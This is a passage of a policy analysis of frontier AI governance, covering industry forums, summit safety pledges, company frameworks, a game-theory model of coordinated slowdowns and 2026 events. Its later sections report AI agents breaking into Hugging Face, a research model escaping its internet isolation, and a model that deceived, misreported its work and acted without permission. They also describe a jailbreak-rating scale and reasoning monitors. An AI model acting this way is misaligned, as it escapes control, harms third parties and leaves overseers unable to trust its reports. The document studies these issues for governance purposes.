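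The Forum's reports mostly describe what companies already do. On its home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, the Forum introduced its report on capability tests as a snapshot of current practices. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) left open how companies should choose a baseline, the point of comparison for judging how much danger a new model adds. This choice matters because if the baseline is whatever other models can already do, a company can release a dangerous model and truthfully say that it added very little danger.

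The same difficulty affects the Forum's newest work, a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents the scale as preliminary. An assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explained, a zero for capability means that an attacker gains nothing over existing models and tools. As those models and tools improve, the same jailbreak can score lower even though the model is no harder to misuse.

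A shared scale is still worth having. Without one, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, or a company may spend a week on a trivial flaw while a serious one waits. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and has advised people not to rely on the first version until then. Representatives of five members welcomed the scale in the announcement. Meta's did not, though this may not be significant. None of the five said that a critical rating would make their company delay a release.

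### What the Forum can stop a member doing

None of the Forum's published work prohibits members from training or releasing a model. The entry conditions are procedural, since they require guidelines and reviews but not particular review findings. The information-sharing agreement sets up a process that members may use or ignore. Neither the fund's grants nor the technical reports require members to make commitments about their models.

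Its May 2025 paper on biological risk comes closer, describing an emerging consensus on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. A rule could use a threshold like that. But "may" again leaves the decision to each company, and the Forum did not say that a model past the threshold must stay off the market.

Members have made their substantive promises outside the Forum, in their own safety frameworks or at summits. The Forum helps them write better frameworks but has announced no role in checking whether they follow them. The firmest prohibition the Forum itself has produced bars members from using one another's warnings for anything except safety. This rule may be enforceable, since it is part of a signed agreement with legal protections, but it protects the companies from each other and does not directly benefit the public.

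Stan reported that Bill Gates had called self-regulation insufficient for AI in September 2026, and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg had also criticised it. Neither was speaking about the Forum in particular, but the criticism applies to it because it is a trade body whose members pay all its fees and fill its board, and it has no known penalty for bad behaviour. Responsible Care, the chemical makers' programme, had the same weaknesses before 2005, but researchers could at least check its members against public data on toxic releases. There is no comparable public data on the flaws that AI companies find in their own models.

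Giving the Forum the power to expel members might not help much. An expelled company would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks, so its users would be less safe, and the remaining members would no longer hear about the flaws it found. Expulsion from FINRA, the brokers' regulator, hurts a firm because it can't trade without being a member, whereas a company can build frontier models without belonging to the Forum, as SpaceXAI does.

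The Forum's defenders would say it is being judged by a job it was never meant to do. In its May 2026 paper, the Forum argued that companies share less when they fear that a regulator, a rival or a court will use the information against them. It distinguished voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a law or an order requires a company to notify the authorities after a defined event. If mentioning a near miss in a forum triggered that duty, companies would soon mention very few. The Forum also warned that vague reporting rules produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find.

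A regulator can't sensibly ban models above a certain level of danger until someone can reliably measure that danger, and developers know more about how to do so than most officials do. Meserole told Congress that the Forum was contributing to efforts to set standards, and pointed to a draft American standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. If some of the Forum's work ends up in a formal standard, a regulator or an insurer could later require companies to follow it.

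This is a good reason to build trust and tests first, but a weaker reason to stop there. The Forum is more than three years old and has published no plan for turning its methods into obligations. INPO's experience also shows that people can be candid despite some consequences, since plant staff talk to its inspectors even though the insurer, and sometimes the regulator, may act on the results. The Forum offers its members similar secrecy, but has no insurer or regulator behind it to act on what it learns.

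### Why three members wanted another body

In his June testimony, Meserole said he would not advocate specific policies, but he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, saying new institutions would be slower and less effective. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the White House had told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved. By mid-September the three companies, all founders of the Forum, were planning a new institution, although the Forum might have seemed the natural place to seek that agreement.

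SAFA, the planned body, would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and define what the companies' voluntary pledges mean in practice. Whoever does that work will sometimes have to tell a company that it has fallen short. If the Forum had tried to take this on, its members might have become more careful about what they told it, which suggests why SAFA was planned as a separate body.

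## Company pledges at government summits, 2023 to 2026

Members of the Frontier Model Forum made their firmest promises about their own models outside the Forum, at government-hosted meetings. The host and subject changed almost every time, but many of the same companies returned, once on the day an earlier promise was due. It therefore makes sense to treat the meetings as one recurring forum and check its record.

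### The White House, July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The other four covered labels for AI-made audio and images, public reports on models, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

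The White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 short extracts, such as the promise of a programme to detect insider threats. For each extract, a company scored one if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately made all 480 judgements, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

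The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. This is only weak evidence that the Forum improved its members' behaviour, because all six were also among the first to sign, and the Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines.

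The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but noted that for every security measure on their list, at least one company had shown publicly that it had taken it.

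Some high scores were also less impressive than they looked. The average score for labeling AI-made content was 92.2%, partly because companies without audio or image models automatically got full marks. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

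The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 to compare them with. They suggested that signatories to future pledges report after six months on what they had done to meet each commitment. Disclosure can also decline later. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Over that time, Meta fell from first to fifth and OpenAI from second to sixth.

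At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release, a narrower promise that was easier to check. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

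The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further than either meeting. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text.

Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples. It would also explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds, and would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk low enough. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

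Suppose Larch, the invented developer, had signed. It might decide that a model is intolerable if it can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. If its next model could do this and Larch's filters did not reliably prevent it, Larch would have to hold the model back. But Larch itself would set the threshold, run the test and judge the filters. The text allowed for outside evaluators and called for governments to have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but it gave neither a veto.

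The companies also had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This procedural promise was the only one with a date, and anyone could check online whether a company had kept it. An outsider would have needed access to Larch's model, however, to find out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The text also allowed a company's approach to meeting the commitments to "evolve in the future", provided that the company explained the change publicly. That is reasonable for a young science, but nobody was responsible for judging whether a change improved the company's method or abandoned its promise.

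Twenty-seven nations also agreed to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Common thresholds would have stopped each company from choosing its own, but the frameworks that followed still set different ones.

### Who met the deadline

The Paris deadline works as a rough natural experiment, because the companies had a clear task, a fixed date and no penalty for missing it. Three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already finished detailed policies before they signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models. The real test is therefore whether the other thirteen met the deadline.

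MLex (2025), a news service, reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed, which left them three days to publish a safety policy by the summit deadline. The table shows which signatories had published one, according to two versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one from soon after the deadline and one from about December 2025.

| What the company did | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
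|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published one in time for Paris | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
| Published a draft, then a final version late | xAI | None |
| Published late | None | Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

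Of the thirteen companies that started without a framework, six finished one on time. xAI had a draft by the deadline, and its current version dates from August 2025, six months later. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but neither document was a plan for managing severe risks. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published nothing by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit.

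The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, also assessed the quality of the documents. It found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Ten of the original signatories had published at least a draft, so the six that fell short were presumably the ones with no suitable document. The Midas Project faulted Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had both published something.

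The deadline probably helped. Three of these companies had written frameworks in the eight months before Seoul, and seven more produced at least a draft in the nine months after it. Several of the frameworks appeared only in the last days before Paris, which is consistent with research on bargaining. But some companies might have published anyway, since European rules with a similar requirement were on the way. The Frontier Model Forum was also helping its members with this work, and all six were on time.

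Missing the deadline had few consequences. Mistral and Zhipu still counted as signatories more than a year later, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026. Mistral has objected to how the Future of Life Institute grades companies, though not specifically over the missing framework. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that anyone can download its models, so the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. But the Seoul promise also covered the decision to release a model, which Mistral makes, not its customers.

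### What the frameworks contained

By December 2025, twelve companies, including Magic and Nvidia, had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their contents, and five of the elements in the comparison relate directly to the Seoul promises.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
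| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Plans for oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies had plans for updating their frameworks, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had the first three elements in the table. So about a year and a half after Seoul, six of the sixteen original signatories had published a document covering the central promise to define an intolerable risk and stop if they couldn't reduce it.

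METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strict it was, and the companies' wording varied widely. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere's framework dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, not the catastrophes that the Seoul text mainly addressed.

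The companies also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI was concerned with attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind gave no figure. A lower threshold does not by itself make a policy stricter. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, and gave its framework a D, compared with a C+ for OpenAI's.

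The people who run the business usually also make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Meta's chief AI officer makes the final decision there. The Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

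Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether a company follows its framework. The Institute's report lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey response. Under the Seoul text, companies should give their governments, "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with the authorities if one of its models posed a serious, unaddressed risk to the public.

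### How the frameworks have changed

The frameworks have become more detailed since 2025, partly because new laws require large developers to publish them. Google DeepMind's framework now covers models that manipulate people or pursue goals their developer didn't intend, and applies to some models used only inside the company. Meta's April 2026 version added the risk of losing control of a model. Anthropic revises its policy most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4.

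Over the same period, the promise to stop became weaker. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, published in February 2026, replaced several binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, these included the decision to consider a pause, and Anthropic explicitly did not commit to following them on its own. The Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause by themselves as their models approached danger thresholds.

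Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models, as long as the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, it announces the change, and it still protects people better than its competitors do. Anthropic may partly justify going ahead with a model by comparing the model's abilities and safeguards with those of rivals. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board, must explicitly approve.

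Conditions that depend on rivals' releases raise the problem of baselines, which the Frontier Model Forum left unresolved. The Seoul text would have required Larch to withhold its pathogen model if the filters failed. With such a condition added, Larch could release the model once another company had released a similar one, so the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

The companies make a serious argument that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one may take its place. When Anthropic loosened its promises, it also added checks, and it now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But it exchanged part of a substantive commitment for procedural ones, an approval and a report, and it can complete both and still release the model.

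The Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, as Axios noted, and several of its seven reviewers share that concern, so their grades are open to argument. But anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. It is harder to say whether the changes broke the Seoul promise, and the signatories had appointed nobody to decide. A company could argue that its approach had merely evolved, as the text allowed. A critic could reply that the text let companies change their methods but still required them to keep risks below their thresholds.

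### Paris and New Delhi

France had priorities other than safety when the frameworks fell due. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described the Paris summit as a successful fundraiser, at which President Macron presented an alternative to American or Chinese leadership in AI governance. The two earlier summits had concentrated on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported that leaders in Paris preferred to talk about innovation and faster progress, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the meeting a "missed opportunity".

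A summit deadline is most useful if someone at the summit checks which promises have been kept and asks about the rest. The Midas Project did this from outside, and the companies that had published nothing could ignore it. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* argued that governments should have turned the earlier pledges into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. The Paris declaration included no such requirements, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it.

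Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, but other Chinese companies later made a set of commitments at home that closely resembled them, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Like the Seoul signatories, they promised red-teaming and openness about what their models could do. DeepSeek and Alibaba joined the Chinese pledge, but neither had published its own safety framework by June 2026.

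The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi emphasized voluntary measures led by industry, which left the next step to the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the summit that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean building the dangerous system before the rules for it. That same month, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause.

### The lunch at Évian

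By June 2026, some executives were asking governments for a new institution. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman spoke first among the chief executives at the G7 leaders' lunch on 17 June and proposed an international forum on advanced models. The forum would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give countries a place to cooperate.

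Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to have organised access to frontier models and to trade in chips without China. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who was not a neutral observer, told reporters that the countries and companies present were coming to agree on the idea of a forum.

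For other governments at Évian, safety standards were partly a way to secure access to frontier models, which had become an urgent concern. Five days earlier, the United States had placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and Anthropic had switched both off worldwide to comply. Lehane hoped that common standards would help keep frontier models available abroad.

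The export controls also contrasted awkwardly with the summit pledges. A government order had taken two leading models off the market, which no summit had the power to do to its signatories. Companies do sometimes hold back by choice. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to people defending computer systems before the order came, but it was free to reverse that decision.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, and accounts described it as a conversation rather than a negotiation. Tanner and colleagues reported that the leaders adopted nine declarations at the summit, including a call to make the digital world safer for children, with AI systems suited to their age. Under its existing scheme for AI companies, the G7 asks them only to fill in a public questionnaire about their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2026, but Meta and Mistral had not,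 although both sent executives to the lunch.

Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and he chaired for seven years. The Board cannot fine a bank, but its members include central banks and financial regulators that can write its standards into their own rules. An AI forum would need members with similar powers at home. The United States, the forum's proposed leader, had shown with the export controls that it could stop a model, but its executive order of 2 June had ruled out requiring developers to get approval before releasing one.

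## The September 2026 calls to slow development together

The next attempt at agreement, which no government convened, came on Saturday 12 September 2026, when the leaders of four rival companies said within nine hours of one another that AI development should slow down.

Some of their employees had already asked for this in July, when 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

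A series of accidents strengthened their case. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 18 September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins by their models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, as The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* reported.

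### Four leaders, several meanings of "slow"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had chosen to stay out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". According to Berkowitz's timeline, Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, agreed at 7 p.m.

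They did not all endorse the same thing. Altman made the most definite promise, that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, as ABC News reported. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through, and he connected the essay to Google DeepMind's own call for a standards body. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

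Meta was not among the four. A month earlier, the PYMNTS article *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had contrasted Meta's pace with OpenAI's.

### What Anthropic promised and what it asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

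Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. "Pacing" meant that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. It did not mean halting training.

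Anthropic promised to take only the first of Amodei's three steps unilaterally. It would give outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, employee-like access to examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The commitment was procedural: it let outsiders watch Anthropic but did not limit how fast the company developed AI.

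He asked rivals to admit evaluators too, and to agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Because laws take time, he wanted the companies to start working on standards voluntarily, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

His largest requests were to governments. He wanted the United States to require evaluators at every frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Finally, he wanted democratic governments to keep advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with it.

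That agreement could take four forms, from least to most difficult. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses (such as making biological weapons), test models before release, set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, or pause development altogether.

### Why agreeing was not enough

Even if the four leaders had meant the same thing by "slow", each company would still have had a reason to cheat. A simple game shows when a company gains more by cheating than by holding back. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has one rival, Rowan. In every period, each company either restrains itself or races. Each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

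Each company weights the next period by d, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. A low d can mean that a company is impatient or that it expects the race to end soon. Larch will restrain itself until it discovers that Rowan has cheated, which takes k periods, and will then race permanently.

If Rowan keeps its word, it gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If it cheats, it gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth [5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping its word is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or:

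d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a bigger prize for racing alone.

| Periods before Larch finds out (k) | Smallest d if racing alone pays 5 | Smallest d if it pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The agreement is more fragile when a breach takes longer to detect. If the companies are otherwise perfectly patient and Larch detects a breach after one period, the agreement can hold with up to a 50% chance in each period that the race is about to end. If detection takes four periods, that limit falls to about 16%.

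Evaluators inside each company could therefore help a great deal if rivals learn what they find. Frequent meetings help for the same reason, though they would achieve little if nobody brought evidence. If the companies exchange evidence only every four months, a company that cheats may get a four-month head start.

Neither remedy works well near the end of a race. If both companies know which period is the last, each will race in it, because no punishment can follow. Restraint in the period before that then goes unrewarded too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start. This is a problem for Amodei's argument, because a company that believes AI is about to improve itself very quickly has a strong reason to want a slowdown but little reason to trust that others will keep to it.

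How much the winner stands to gain matters too. President Trump responded to the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and people who believe this are playing the game in the last column. Amodei repeated the phrase approvingly after the White House meeting on 29 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), though he added that the risks were real.

Fear has the opposite effect. If both companies expected a race to end in disaster, worth −3 to each instead of 1, the required 0.5 would fall to 0.25. The summer's accidents may have made agreement easier by making that expectation more believable. But in reality more than two companies are competing, and one that stays out can ruin the agreement for the rest.

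### An earlier design for stopping together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a more precise agreement three years earlier, in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
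4. Researchers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most because it lets a developer report a danger without giving its rivals the lead. Suppose Larch's new model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid. Under an ordinary safety framework, Larch would stop while its rival Rowan carried on, but under this scheme both would stop the relevant work.

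Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds companies to it. In another, the developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In a third, they share a single auditor, who tests everyone's models and whose findings trigger the pause. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the idea was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, particularly in antitrust law.

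A shared auditor would shorten the delay in the game, since one organisation would see a failure at any member. But a company that expects a bad result to stop the whole industry may test less thoroughly, so someone else needs to choose the tests.

Amodei's speed limit would be harder to check than a pause after a failed test. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express objected that satellites can count missiles, while nobody has built a tool to measure the speed of self-improvement. In September the four companies had only made public statements, which left enforcement to public pressure and fell short of even the second version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

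### Companies that slowed down alone

A company that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0 in the game, and could get 1 by racing too. Anthropic's safety policy has moved toward less restraint, as the game would predict. In 2023 the company promised to define the safeguards for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 without all the warning-sign tests it had promised for the next level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision.

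In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together. These positions are consistent if he thought that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful developer. They are also convenient for Anthropic, because a company that will slow down only if others do may never have to slow down.

OpenAI slowed down alone in August. On 7 August it suspended work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Altman wrote that the field would need shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI pauses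 AI model training, slows development pace amid safety concerns*.

OpenAI had a concrete safety reason for its two-week pause. Its own rules required stronger safeguards because Astra might have crossed a threshold for hacking ability, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). The company was also building a system that would alert staff within 30 minutes if a model's reasoning looked suspicious, which would need 20% more computing power. But Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI did not answer when asked when the two weeks had begun, so a rival would have struggled to verify even this pause.

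OpenAI's suspension of work on GPT-6 Astra was also short. The company had released the model by early September, about four weeks after the suspension began, and described it as its most aligned model yet. Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more often than two earlier models.

Another accident followed on 20 September, when a research model OpenAI was training got around its isolation from the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and testing of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

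On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a different model, Astra 6.1, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

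This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a test result. But OpenAI had chosen the test and set the passing threshold, and its decision did not bind anyone else. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic and Google would have had to check whether their own models had the same fault, and perhaps stop related work until they knew.

### The objections

Trump rejected the proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responded by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries commonly acquire regulation for their own benefit. That would explain why AI leaders might seek regulation, but it does little to support Amodei's case because it suggests a self-interested motive.

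Several critics made Stigler's argument against Amodei. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) described the plan as a way for Anthropic to raise rivals' costs by accepting evaluators first and then asking the state to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that only large, established companies could easily afford the new rules.

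A rule can prevent an accident even if the critics are right that it would benefit Anthropic. Their argument is most useful for drafting rules. For example, rules that applied only to the most capable models would burden small companies less.

Il Foglio also complained that Amodei had not explained how he reached his forecast of an internet takeover within six to 12 months. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the incident alone cannot support such a precise timeline. Even without one, a serious chance that AI's abilities will grow faster than people's control over them is enough to justify slowing down.

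David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman had already partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety.

Amodei conceded much of the point about China. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put that lead at six to 12 months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But he had hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. By his figures, an American slowdown could provide a year at most, unless the lead grew or China slowed down as well.

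He wanted export controls to widen the lead. The New Indian Express found that this approach may be misdirected, citing a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two sides. In the model, a trailing side stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. It will be hard to persuade Beijing of a shared danger while also trying to slow its progress.

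Other critics supported a slowdown but distrusted the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei answers that regulation would be the most effective method and that voluntary work should run alongside it. That is reasonable as long as the voluntary work does not become an excuse to delay regulation.

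### What had changed by December

Anthropic kept its promise on outside evaluators, with limits. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge publicly, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

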